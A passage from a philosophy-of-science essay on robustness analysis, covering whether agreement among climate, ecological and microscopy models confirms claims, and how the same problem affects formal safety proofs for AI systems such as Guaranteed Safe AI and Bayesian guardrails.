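Modellers can test whether R needs C by running their models with only natural influences, mainly volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun. Lehtinen reports that these control runs fail to reproduce the observed warming of about 1°C. Adding the particles in air pollution makes the fit worse, because on balance they cool the planet. In its 2013 report, the IPCC judged it "virtually certain" that the climate's own chaotic fluctuations could not by themselves account for the warming since 1951.

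Control runs show that R requires greenhouse forcing, at least in these models. Swapping one treatment of clouds for another shows only that R does not depend on a particular treatment. Lehtinen points out that the useful finding here is a failure of robustness, since R disappears without C.

However, a control run keeps the model's other assumptions. If every model underestimated the effect of the sun, the runs without greenhouse gases would come out too cool because of that error, rather than because the gases were missing. Lehtinen adds that climate models contain hundreds of thousands of lines of code, some unchanged for decades, so an old error could in principle produce a successful result. Evidence from outside the models reduces this worry. Physicists can measure in a laboratory, without any of that code, how carbon dioxide absorbs radiation. Anyone who attributes the warming to the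 sun would also have to explain the models' other successes, such as getting the height of the tropopause right, the level at which air stops cooling with altitude.

### The same past and different futures

Another worry is that modellers adjust their models to fit past data and then count the fit as a success. Steele and Werndl, in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, argue that using the same data to calibrate and confirm a model can be entirely proper. The control runs suggest why. If some plausible setting of a model with greenhouse forcing fits the temperature record, and no plausible setting of a model without it does, the record favours greenhouse forcing even if modellers also used the record to choose the setting.

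But models that fit past warming equally well may predict different amounts of future warming. Ignoring the time the oceans take to warm, the rise in temperature is roughly the net forcing, measured in watts per square metre, multiplied by the warming per unit of forcing. Suppose one model has a net forcing of 2 units so far and a response of 0.5°C per unit. In another, air pollution has cancelled more of the greenhouse effect, so the net forcing is only 1.25 units, but the response is 0.8°C per unit. Both give the observed 1°C. If the net forcing later reaches 4 units, the first model gives 2°C of warming and the second gives 3.2°C.

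The thermometer record supports both models' forecast of further warming, but it cannot show which figure is right. Similarly, the real models behind the IPCC's 2021 report all predicted that more carbon dioxide would warm the planet, but their equilibrium climate sensitivity ranged from 1.8°C to 5.6°C. The IPCC judged from several kinds of evidence that the real value was probably between 2.5°C and 4°C, so some of the models ran too warm, largely because of how they represented clouds.

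### Parker's three conditions

In 2011 the philosopher Wendy Parker asked when agreement among climate models about the future is significant, and examined arguments about truth, confidence and security.

The argument about truth works only if at least one model in the ensemble is likely to be right about the hypothesis. This is the earlier inequality with "adequate" in place of "true". To show this, scientists would need models that cover the main uncertainties, or a record of successful forecasts of the same kind. But Lloyd describes these ensembles as "convenience-based" because nobody designed them to explore the possibilities systematically. Forecasts for 2100 also take decades to check.

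The argument about confidence works only if agreement is considerably more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Models with the same errors might agree whether or not the hypothesis is true. The argument about security works only if agreement shows that the evidence would still support the hypothesis if some assumption were false. Agreement cannot show this for an assumption that every model shares.

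Parker found that climate models did not clearly meet any of these conditions. In words that Dethier quotes, she denied that one could infer "that scientists' confidence in the hypothesis should be significantly increased". Dethier reports that philosophers usually attribute this to the models' lack of independence. He rejects that explanation because he thinks confirmation requires only "extremely minimal" variation. He and Parker could both be right, since a very small rise in probability is confirmation but not a significant increase in confidence.

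The lack of independence is nevertheless large enough to measure. Research centres borrow code from one another, and in 2011 Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated from similarities in the models' errors that 24 climate models were worth only about 8 independent ones. A standard formula shows what that implies for adding more. If the errors of every pair of n models have the same correlation ρ, averaging the models reduces error as much as averaging

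n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. For 24 models to be worth 8, ρ must be about 0.087. With the same correlation, 48 models would be worth only 9.4. Even the effective count omits part of the problem, because an error of the same size in every model would remain in the average however many models there were.

### Evidence for parts that modellers can replace

Lloyd counts evidence for a model's treatment of clouds or ice as support for the whole family of models. Lehtinen argues that such evidence supports the forecast RM only if every derivation of RM uses that treatment.

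Lehtinen's example is Arctic sea ice. In the models for the IPCC's 2007 report, summer ice melted more slowly than in reality. After modellers improved the atmosphere and ice components, about a quarter of the models for the 2013 report gave the right extent. Lehtinen's analysis assumes that the old and new models all forecast further warming. If so, the forecast did not depend on the faulty ice component, and the error about ice does not count against it. By the same reasoning, direct evidence for the new ice component does not support the warming forecast.

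Ryan O'Loughlin and Dan Li objected to Lehtinen's argument in 2022. As Lehtinen reports, they took it to assume that rival auxiliaries are incompatible, or that each is simply true or false. In practice, two treatments of clouds may have much in common. Lehtinen replies that his argument requires neither assumption, because it concerns only whether RM needs the auxiliary. If two cloud components overlap, evidence for their common content can support RM, but evidence for the parts that differ cannot. He agrees with O'Loughlin and Li that direct evidence for auxiliaries matters for judging how probable the forecast is overall.

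This reply works only if modellers can identify the common content. A car needs a working battery, but not any particular one, so evidence that its present battery works is a reason to expect the car to start. Similarly, a forecast of warming above 3°C may need a reasonably accurate treatment of clouds without depending on a specific one. Lehtinen could add "the treatment of clouds is reasonably accurate" to the list of shared assumptions. Evidence for either cloud component would then support the forecast, much as Lloyd says.

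Components also interact, which makes it hard to tell which ones a result depends on. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that when a new component improves a climate model, modellers often cannot tell whether the component is better in itself or just works better with the rest of the model. Lehtinen answers that they could in principle find out by trying every combination. With two versions of each component, that takes 64 models for six components and more than a million for 20, and he acknowledges that real climate models contain thousands of assumptions.

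### An assumption with a probability of zero

McLoone (2023), in *How to Think About Indirect Confirmation*, argues that indirect confirmation is unsound as a general rule. Suppose a theory consists of two unrelated claims, that it will rain in Paris tomorrow and that a coin will land heads. A reliable forecast of rain raises the probability of the first claim from 0.5 to 0.9, and therefore that of the whole theory from 0.25 to 0.45. The theory implies that the coin will land heads, but the forecast leaves the probability of heads at 0.5.

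McLoone allows that indirect confirmation can work when the claims are suitably related, for example as effects of a common cause. The main example is Johannes Kepler's use of data on the elliptical orbit of Mars to justify a claim about the Earth's orbit. The climate case seems to have this form too. Suppose that strong greenhouse forcing has a probability of 0.5 and makes both past and future warming certain. Without it, each has a probability of 0.3, independently of the other. The initial probability of future warming is then 0.65. Observing past warming raises the probability of strong forcing to 0.77, which raises the probability of future warming to 0.84.

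According to Lehtinen, McLoone also argues that a component known to be false cannot pass on any support. In the two models above, R and RM both depend on C and A2, as far as the derivations show. If A2 is known to be false, then Pr(C & A2) = 0, and by Bayes's theorem no evidence can raise a probability of zero. The thermometer record would then be unable to support the forecast through C & A2.

Lehtinen replies that by this standard evidence could never confirm any model, since all models contain idealizations. He adds that a modeller may have good reason to think A2 is unnecessary before anyone has replaced it. She might, for example, expect C, A1, A3 and A4 to yield both results. She can then treat C alone as the link, and C can have a probability well above zero. The chance that A2 is needed weakens the support but does not remove it. Lehtinen calls this only a preliminary outline.

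The reply meets McLoone's objection if the modeller's expectation about A2 has some basis, but not if both results depend on A2. In that case, one could replace A2 with the claim that it is accurate enough for the purpose, which may be probable even though A2 is strictly false. Ignoring air drag is accurate enough for a shot put but not for a baseball, so this approach requires evidence about the size of the error. Lehtinen thinks that the size hardly matters, and that the modeller should ask only whether the results depend on A2. That seems right only when they do not.

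### The contributions of agreement and observation

The earlier table shows roughly how much the thermometer record and the agreement between models each contributed. With one derivation of each result, the record raised the probability of RM from 0.5 to 0.60. Agreement then raised it to 0.76, which was more than half of the total increase. But without the record, the probability would have stayed at 0.5 however many models agreed. Lehtinen himself writes in his 2016 paper, "Only empirical evidence can ultimately do the confirming." With a weaker record, which could raise the probability only to 0.6 when both results depended on C, the same agreement would add 0.04 instead of 0.16.

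Agreement also adds less when scientists already understand the core well. If r and s both start at 0.95, the thermometer record alone raises the probability of RM to 0.86, and further agreement that brings r and s to 0.99 raises it only to 0.89. The forecast that more greenhouse gases will cause more warming is probably close to this case, because scientists have measured how the gases absorb radiation and the control runs show what happens in the models without them. Agreement could add more to a forecast of the exact amount of warming, which is less certain, but the models disagree about that amount. When the IPCC narrowed its range for climate sensitivity in 2021, it relied on recent warming, evidence about ancient climates and studies of processes such as cloud formation, not on a count of the models.

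## Robustness analysis as exploration and error-finding

Critics who deny that agreement among models supports claims about the world can still think models worth comparing. In *Buyer beware*, Odenbaugh and Alexandrova conclude that robustness analysis is a method of discovery rather than confirmation. Discovery here means arriving at a hypothesis, and confirmation means finding support for it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake that had seized its own tail. The dream gave him a hypothesis worth testing, but no evidence for it.

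In 2010, the philosopher Patrick Forber proposed a more definite use for comparing models, which is to narrow the set of possible explanations before scientists start testing them against data. Suppose, for example, that an ecologist has three explanations for the wartime shift towards predatory fish in the Adriatic: less fishing, more food for the prey, or slower breeding by the prey. Slower breeding does not favour the predators in any of the three models, although it sounds like a reasonable explanation because fewer young prey should leave predators with a larger share of the total. With the earlier figures, cutting the prey's growth rate from 1 to 0.8 lowers the number of predators per prey animal from 1 to 0.8 in the Lotka–Volterra model, and from 0.8 to 0.64 when a carrying capacity is added. The ratio does not change in the model where each predator's catch depends on the number of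 prey per predator. The ecologist can therefore drop the third explanation if she trusts the models this far.

Dropping slower breeding changes how much later observations support the remaining explanations. Suppose she had given slower breeding a probability of 0.4, and less fishing and more food 0.3 each. She then finds that the number of prey fell during the war, which she had given a probability of 0.8 if the cause was less fishing or slower breeding, but only 0.2 if it was more food. If she has kept all three explanations, the finding raises the probability of less fishing from 0.3 to 0.39. If she had dropped slower breeding, the finding raises it from 0.5 to 0.8.

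### Other reasons to vary a model

*Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen 2023) surveys the uses that robustness analysis still has if agreement among models confirms nothing. One is to form more precise causal hypotheses. In 2003, for example, Alexander Laurie and Narendra Jaggi let the people in Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation look further than the adjacent squares. Varying how far they look shows how that distance affects segregation in the model, and a sociologist can then investigate the effect in a city.

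Another use is to look for confounders, factors that affect both a supposed cause and its supposed effect. Warm weather might bring out more fishing boats and also help the prey breed. An ecologist can add weather to the model and calculate how much of the apparent effect of fishing the weather could produce.

Modellers in some fields vary the inputs to find out which matter most, regardless of whether any result stays the same. In the predator–prey model with a carrying capacity of 50, raising the capacity by 10 per cent increases the number of predators by about 2 per cent and leaves the number of prey unchanged. Raising the prey's growth rate by 10 per cent increases the number of predators by 10 per cent. An ecologist who wants to predict the number of predators should therefore measure the growth rate first.

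Modellers also use familiar results to calibrate new techniques, as a shopkeeper might test new scales with a one-kilogram weight. It is sensible to use the Volterra principle as a design requirement, as Houkes and Vaesen accused Weisberg and Reisman of doing, when the simulation is meant for studying something else.

### What a failure to agree can locate

Disagreement among models can be more useful than agreement. In 2010 Kevin Zollman modelled scientists who share results while choosing between two theories. He found that communities with fewer links between members could be more reliable, because a misleading early result was less likely to persuade everyone at once. Some models built on a different framework gave similar results, but in 2018 AnneMarie Borg and colleagues failed to reproduce his finding with a simulation in which scientists exchange arguments. According to a survey by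 Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, Borg's team traced the difference to assumptions that the earlier models lacked, which helps to specify the kind of research Zollman's result applies to. The survey suggests that finding failures to reproduce a result may be the main benefit of changing a model's whole framework.

The inference is cleanest when two models differ in one assumption:

C, A1 and A2 together imply R, but they do not if A1′ replaces A1. Therefore, given C and A2, R depends on the difference between A1 and A1′.

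When replacing an assumption makes a result R disappear, the modeller learns what to investigate in the target, as with self-limitation among predators. If the models had agreed, she would have learned only that the assumption was unnecessary for R. Suppose she believes that exactly one of ten false assumptions is responsible for R, and considers them equally likely. If she replaces one and still gets R, nine candidates remain, but if R disappears, she has identified the responsible assumption.

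However, she had only a one in ten chance of making R disappear. If she replaced five assumptions at once, and they did not interact, either outcome would leave five assumptions that R might depend on. She learns more from disagreement than from agreement in the first case because disagreement was less likely, so failures are not always more informative.

Disagreement also does not show which model is wrong. If R disappears when A1′ replaces A1, A1 may have been producing R artificially, or A1′ may introduce an error of its own. Bacteriologists spent years on a problem of this form.

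### Mesosomes with and without fixative

In the 1950s, biologists usually prepared bacteria for an electron microscope by treating them with a chemical fixative such as osmium tetroxide, embedding them and cutting them into very thin sections. In 1953 Chapman and Hillier saw dense bodies in their sections, close to where a new wall was forming across the cell. Philip Fitz-James named them mesosomes in 1960. Biologists later suggested that mesosomes produced energy, secreted substances or helped to copy DNA. In *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'* (2023), Nanne Nanninga recalls a model in which each mesosome split in two, separating the cell's two copies of its DNA.

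Freeze-fracturing let microscopists look inside a cell without fixing it. They froze the cell, broke it open in a vacuum and made a metal replica of the broken surface. The results at first seemed to support the older method, since *Structural Features of Mesosomes (Chondrioids) of Bacillus subtilis After Freeze-Etching* (Nanninga, 1968) described mesosomes and their envelopes. By 1971, however, Nanninga had found only a few mesosomes in young unfixed cells, and many in cells fixed with osmium before freezing.

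Higgins and Daneo-Moore, in *Factors Influencing the Frequency of Mesosomes Observed in Fixed and Unfixed Cells* (1974), measured the difference in another species, *Streptococcus faecalis*. They examined at least 50 cells for each preparation and recorded how many contained mesosomes:

| Treatment | Thin sections | Freeze fractures |
|---|---|---|
| Glutaraldehyde first | 78% | 72% |
| Osmium tetroxide | 68% | 65% in the cleanest fractures |
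| No fixative | — | 5% |
| No fixative, glycerol added to chilled cells | — | 50% |

With glutaraldehyde as the fixative, cutting the cells or breaking them made little difference. Leaving out the fixative while still freeze-fracturing the cells reduced the figure from 72 to 5 per cent. The comparison therefore showed that the result depended on the fixative.

But two explanations fitted that finding. The fixative might create mesosomes, or it might stabilize real ones that the microscopist would otherwise miss. Higgins and Daneo-Moore tested one version of the first explanation, in which cells keep making some molecules after they stop making others, and this imbalance produces mesosomes. They found that the fixatives rapidly halted the production of DNA, RNA and protein. Glycerol also made mesosomes appear in half of the unfixed cells. They concluded that mesosomes exist in unfixed cells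 but usually break straight across, which makes them hard to see in a replica.

This conclusion was wrong. Their experiments counted against the growth of new membrane during fixation, but the chemicals might still have rearranged the cell's existing membrane. Glycerol might also have rearranged membrane instead of revealing structures that were already there.

In *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria*, Dubochet, McDowall and colleagues (1983) used a method that could distinguish between the two explanations. They froze bacteria without letting the water crystallize, then cut thin sections from the frozen cells without fixing, staining or drying them. Because the cells were cut rather than fractured, a real mesosome could not be missed because of the way it broke. They confirmed that mesosomes are artifacts that appear in large numbers during osmium fixation.

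Schupbach leaves out a step when he says that the dependence of mesosomes on sample preparation exposed them as an artifact. Higgins and Daneo-Moore had measured that dependence and still believed mesosomes were real, since it was predicted whether mesosomes were real structures or artifacts.

Philosophers disagree about what the episode implies for robustness. Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that it counts against the method, since microscopists had spent 15 years treating micrographs from varied preparations as evidence for mesosomes. Culp (1994) disagreed, arguing in *Defending Robustness* that robust reasoning could expose the artifact. Hudson (1999) replied in *Mesosomes* that microscopists had instead relied on "reliable process reasoning", which depends on showing that an experimental process is reliable. Each account fits part of the history. Comparing preparations showed that the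 fixative mattered, but microscopists needed separate reasons to trust the frozen sections over the fixed ones. Many of the preparations that had agreed for 15 years shared a fixation step, so they could share its errors.

Knowing about the artifact has also made it useful. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* (2022) describes mesosome-like structures in bacteria exposed to diaphorin, a compound that inhibits their growth. The structures were not conspicuous in untreated bacteria. Other antibacterial agents have similar effects, which suggests that they alter the cell's membranes.

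### Bycroft's turn to experiment

Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, argues that Levins and Weisberg missed Orzack and Sober's real criticism when they denied that robustness analysis can confirm a model's results on its own. On Bycroft's reading, that criticism was about how to ensure that the models are independent, not about the role of data. Bycroft uses accounts of robustness in experiments to defend a fallible form of the method that incorporates data and can confirm models' results. Bycroft therefore gives the method a role beyond discovery, but concludes, using fishery biology as an example, that it may be of limited use in model-based sciences.

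The mesosome case suggests one reason experimenters have an advantage over modelers. A microscopist who suspects the fixative can leave it out and look at the bacteria again. An ecologist who suspects the formula for a predator's catch can replace it, but will learn only what follows from the new formula. Somebody has to observe predators feeding to find out which formula is better.

Some scientists can test a model's result by building the system it describes. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen cite work by Tarja Knuuttila and Andrea Loettgers on the repressilator, a design for a network of genes whose activity rises and falls in a regular cycle. Synthetic biologists implemented the design in several media to test whether the oscillations were robust. A network built in living cells can fail because of factors missing from the equations.

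### Whether discovery can leave probabilities alone

Kekulé's dream could redirect his research without changing the probability of any hypothesis he had already considered, because it gave him a new one. Comparing models sometimes does the same. But in the fishery example, the ecologist was considering all three explanations from the start. Ruling out slower breeding incrementally confirmed that less fishing was the explanation, raising its probability from 0.3 to 0.5 before she counted any prey. A defender of the discovery-only view can answer that the catch statistics provided the confirmation, and that the models only showed which explanations were compatible with them. This is a reasonable way to describe the case, but the probability still rose when she compared the models.

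A comparison can also redirect research without changing the probability of R. Suppose R is the claim that a certain field would do better with fewer links between its scientists, and a research funder gives it a probability of 0.7. She gives the same probability to the claim that scientists in the field abandon a theory quickly when a rival looks better, and she treats the two claims as independent. After seeing new models, she is convinced that fewer links help if scientists switch quickly, and not otherwise. The probability of R is still 0.7, so the models have not confirmed it. But the probability of R given quick switching has risen from 0.7 to 1. Evidence of quick switching would now confirm R, which gives her a reason to study how quickly the scientists switch.

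The slogan "discovery, not confirmation" is harder to maintain when models disagree. Let H be a claim about the world, and Y the outcome that a new model yields R. Before the derivation, a modeller's probabilities should satisfy

Pr(H) = Pr(Y) × Pr(H | Y) + Pr(not-Y) × Pr(H | not-Y)

Her present confidence is thus a weighted average of what it would be after a success and after a failure. If both are possible and a failure would lower it, a success must raise it. Suppose she gives H a probability of 0.6 and expects the model to yield R with a probability of 0.9. If a failure would reduce H to 0.15, a success must raise it to 0.65. The increase is only a ninth of the decrease, but she must accept it if she accepts the decrease.

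A critic could consistently deny both, and hold that a fragile result is no reason to doubt R because the models never gave any reason to believe it. That may be right for models with no credible connection to their target. It is less plausible for someone who expected a baseball to return at 30 metres per second, added air drag to the model and got 24. The critic might say that she should change her mind because she knows that air is real, not because two models disagree. But she already knew about the air, and she learned from the second model how much it mattered.

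How much a failure should lower confidence depends on what else the scientist believes. Nanninga suspected that mesosomes were an artifact because they were scarce in unfixed cells, and colleagues at conferences responded with disbelief and sometimes open hostility. Higgins and Daneo-Moore found the same scarcity but thought they could explain it. Lehtinen makes a similar point about successes, which can confirm a result, make no difference or even disconfirm it, depending on the data and on what modellers have already derived.

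## What a safety proof in several world models establishes

Some researchers want engineers to prove that a powerful AI system is safe before they let it act. Engineers derive such a proof within a model of the system's surroundings. If they can prove the system safe in several models, they face the same question as ecologists studying the Volterra principle, which is whether agreement among models confirms a claim about the world. In the engineers' case, a mistake common to all the models could injure someone.

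*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known version of the idea, which has three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its environment. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces either a proof that the system always meets the specification in the world model or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

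Without a world model, engineers can prove things only about a system's outputs, for example that a robot never receives a command to exceed 2 metres per second. To prove that the robot won't hurt anyone, they also need a description of what happens after the command. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a set of world models, or a probability distribution over them, instead of just one. They doubt that testing alone can give enough assurance, and they compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, before better theory reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

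Proofs have become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries, work of a kind that used to take experts years. Tolmach and Klaus conclude in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the hard part is now choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

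### Five models of a warehouse robot

A warehouse robot, for example, might carry crates at 2 metres per second. Its specification requires that it never touch anyone while it is moving. When its scanner detects someone within 2.5 metres, the robot makes an emergency stop. The brakes engage after 0.2 seconds and then reduce its speed by 4 metres per second every second.

If a person walks straight towards the robot, the distance it needs is

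(v + u)t + (v²/2 + uv)/a

where v is the robot's speed, u is the person's speed, t is the delay and a is the braking rate. The first term is how much the gap closes before the brakes engage, and the second is how much it closes during braking. For a person who also moves at 2 metres per second, the total is 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3 metres, which leaves 0.2 metres to spare.

The engineers build five models:

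| Model | People | Scanner | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Walk in straight lines at up to 2 m/s | Exact | 2.30 m |
| M2 | Stop and turn at random, at up to 2 m/s | Exact | 2.30 m |
| M3 | Move in any way at up to 2 m/s | Exact | 2.30 m |
| M4 | As in M3 | Distances wrong by up to 10 cm | 2.40 m |
| M5 | As in M3 | Readings up to 0.04 seconds late | 2.46 m |

Each model also gives the scanner a tiny chance of missing a person altogether. In every model, the verifier proves that the probability of harm during one shift is at most one in a million.

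M3 uses a technique that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend for modelling people, whose behaviour is too complex to predict. The model gives a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier has to check that the specification holds for every one. M3 therefore includes everything that can happen in M1 and M2, and M4 and M5 each include everything that can happen in M3. A proof in either M4 or M5 also covers M1, M2 and M3, so the five proofs amount to two.

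All five models take the braking rate from the same simulator, which assumes dry concrete. If the floor is wet and the rate drops to 2, the robot needs 3.8 metres. It would still be moving at about 1 metre per second when it hit a person who kept walking towards it.

### The probability that no model is adequate

For each model Mi, the verifier has proved that the probability of harm is at most ei. Call Mi adequate if the real probability of harm is no higher than that limit. Let wi be the engineer's credence, or degree of belief, that Mi is adequate, and let w0 be the credence that none of the models is. If several models may be adequate at once, the engineer counts each such case under only one of them, so that all the credences add up to 1. Then

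Pr(harm) ≤ w1e1 + w2e2 + … + wnen + w0

The last term is w0 because the proofs don't limit the probability of harm when every model is inadequate, so that probability could be as high as 1.

Suppose there are five models, each ei is one in a million, and w0 is 0.02. The first five terms then add up to 0.00000098, so the bound is about 0.02, or one shift in fifty. Improving every proof until each ei is one in a billion would still leave the bound at about 0.02. This bound restates the earlier lower limit on the probability of R, where R is the claim that nobody gets hurt.

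The bound is pessimistic, since a robot on a wet floor usually won't meet anyone at the wrong moment. If the probability of harm is only 0.01 when no model is adequate, the total is about 0.0002. That is still about 200 times the figure in the proofs. The engineer also needs evidence for the 0.01.

More proofs of the same kind do not lower w0. Adding a sixth model with another pattern of walking on dry concrete would leave w0 unchanged, because M3 already covers every pattern at that speed. To lower w0, engineers need either evidence about the models or a new model that covers a possibility the others omit.

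Dalrymple and colleagues give a related formula in a footnote. If a verifier has proved a policy safe over n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the policy is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 288,000 in an eight-hour shift. Even if ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees safety with a probability of only 0.75. If ε is one in a billion, the probability is 0.9997.

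The formula suits errors that can arise at any moment, such as someone breaking into a run. It is less helpful for the floor, because if the simulator has the wrong braking rate, all five models are wrong from the first step, and a shorter shift does not make that less likely.

### The most cautious plausible theory

An AI system could consider far more than five models. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that weighs many candidate theories of the world by their posterior probabilities (their probabilities given the data so far). Before each action, the guardrail estimates an upper limit on the probability of harm and rejects the action if the limit is too high.

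Averaging the probability of harm across theories can hide a serious risk that only an unlikely theory predicts. Suppose four theories have posteriors of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. Under each of the first three, an action has a one in a million chance of causing harm, but under the fourth the chance is 0.3. The weighted average is about 0.006, so a guardrail that rejects anything above 0.01 would allow the action, even though it has a 0.3 chance of causing harm if the fourth theory is true.

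Bengio and colleagues therefore use the most cautious theory that is still plausible. In the version that does not require independent data, the guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The limit is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps. With α at 0.05, the guardrail drops the fourth theory and the limit is one in a million. With α at 0.004, it keeps the fourth theory and rejects the action.

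They prove that the limit holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

If the true theory had a prior probability of 0.1, an α of 0.004 would be small enough for a δ of 0.05. But the possibility that the limit fails also belongs in the total. If the guardrail accepts only actions with a limit of at most e, then for any one action

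Pr(harm) ≤ e + δ + w0

where w0 is now the credence that none of the candidate theories is true. To bring δ down to one in a million, α would have to be below one in ten million, and the guardrail would have to take seriously theories that the data have almost ruled out.

Bengio and colleagues tested the effect of such caution in a simulated game with ten possible actions, in which too large a reward sets off an explosion and ends the game. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so both explosions and rewards were rare. Explosions were frequent with α close to 1, because the guardrail rarely rejected anything.

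Choosing the most cautious theory does help with one kind of hidden error. The theory that the system records every injury and the theory that it misses some may fit the data equally well until the system misses one. An average over the theories could give the second too little weight, while a guardrail with a small enough α keeps both.

However, the guarantee assumes that the true theory is among the candidates and has a prior probability above zero, which amounts to setting w0 to zero. If the true theory is not a candidate, Bengio and colleagues say that, with independent data, belief will concentrate on the candidates whose predictions come closest to the truth. Those candidates could still be badly wrong about rare events such as an emergency stop on a wet floor. Bengio and colleagues list the need for a complete and correct theory as an open problem.

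### Doubts about world models

Critics of the framework think w0 will stay large for the dangers that matter most. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework only moves the problem, because engineers would still have to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

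Andrew Dickson makes the case at length in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. One of his examples is predicting whether a new virus would harm people, which he thinks would require a physical simulation of the human body over several years. In 2022, the leading cell simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of an especially simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A reader objected that the actual proposals are narrower, such as proving that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain pathogens.

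*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the framework, replies to both critics. It accepts that a guarantee is about a model, but holds that the model only needs to be a sound overapproximation, which can leave a great deal open as long as what really happens is among the possibilities it allows. M3 works this way, since it assumes only a top speed and includes no theory of why people turn left or right.

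This is a good answer to the charge that a world model must be exact, but somebody still has to show that the range is wide enough. A braking rate of "at least 3.9" is inexact, and on a wet floor it is false. Very wide ranges are safer but may make the robot useless. If the engineers allowed for people running at 8 metres per second and a braking rate of 1, the robot would need more than 10 metres to stop safely even at half its normal speed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research priorities, but says that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

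Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be very dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, accurate world models must be possible. But a plan can succeed if the planner is right about what usually happens. A one-in-a-million guarantee requires a model that is right about rare events and that people can check. They reply more convincingly that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

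The largest test of these ideas described here has moved towards software. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple launched. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency dropped plans to fund a team to develop specialized AI for the framework because ordinary frontier models seemed likely to gain the necessary abilities anyway. The programme later cancelled a planned call for applications that involve physical systems. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

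ARIA gave the speed of AI progress as its reason, not doubt about world models. Still, w0 should be easier to reduce for software, because the verifier can work on the same code that the computer will run. Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, cites formally verified components that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Energy, transport and medical devices remain later goals. Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check scientific models with an uncertain causal structure, such as those of epidemics and the climate, for consistency instead of correctness.

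### The brakes and whatever might override them

The replies to Orzack and Sober suggest several ways to reduce w0 for the robot. To compare them, suppose the 0.02 consists of 0.01 for a wet floor, 0.005 for a simulator error that overstates braking even on dry concrete, and 0.005 for everything else.

Weisberg's account requires evidence that the core is present and that nothing pre-empts it. Here the core is that the robot detects people at 2.5 metres and brakes at a rate of 4. The robust theorem is that, other things being equal, a robot with this core won't touch anyone while moving. A machine-checked proof leaves almost no doubt about the theorem, but the engineers still have to find out whether this robot has the core on this floor. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats the match between the verified model and the implemented system as one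 mark of good formal verification, and *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists this match among the things any proof depends on.

Pre-emption is a separate danger, since a forklift might push the robot or a software update might disable its brakes. Dickson describes a real proof with this limit. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not cause the onboard software of the Perseverance Mars lander to fail, but the proof did not cover a short circuit or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the chance of failure from about 0.5 to 0.4.

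### Which assumptions each proof uses

Kuorikoski and colleagues would ask which assumptions the result needs. Engineers can record the assumptions behind each step of a formal proof, whereas an ecologist working by hand might lose track of them. For the robot, the record would show that M4's proof does not assume an exact scanner and that M5's does not assume immediate readings. It would also show that all five proofs use a braking rate of 4, which leaves the dry floor as an undischarged idealization.

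The record helps only if it includes the assumption. If a programmer has typed the number 4 into the equations of motion, a list of the proof's stated premises may omit that value. According to Ammann, as proofs multiply, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need tools that reveal hidden assumptions.

A record of single replacements can also mislead. M4 allows errors in distance and M5 allows late readings, but no model allows both. The verifier has proved the robot safe with either fault alone, but with both at once it needs 2.56 metres and has only 2.5. Until someone builds the combined model, the possibility of both faults occurring together is part of w0.

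### A second simulator

On Schupbach's account, a new model is most useful if it would give a different result if a particular rival explanation were true. One rival explanation is that the proofs succeed only because the simulator miscalculates braking. The engineers could test this by calculating the braking rate with a second simulator.

How much they learn from agreement depends on how likely the second simulator was to repeat an error in the first. Suppose the two would agree with probability 0.95 if the first is correct. If independent programmers wrote the second, the chance that it repeats an error in the first might be 0.1, and agreement then reduces the probability of a simulator error from 0.005 to about 0.0005. If both use the same physics software, that chance might be 0.9, and agreement reduces the probability only to 0.0047.

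Redundant hardware has the same weakness. Two scanners do not fail independently if engineers tuned both of them in one faulty simulator.

A second simulator that also assumed dry concrete would not change the 0.01 for a wet floor, even if it were otherwise perfect. The engineers would have to identify water on the floor as a rival possibility and build a model that includes it.

### Stops instead of collisions

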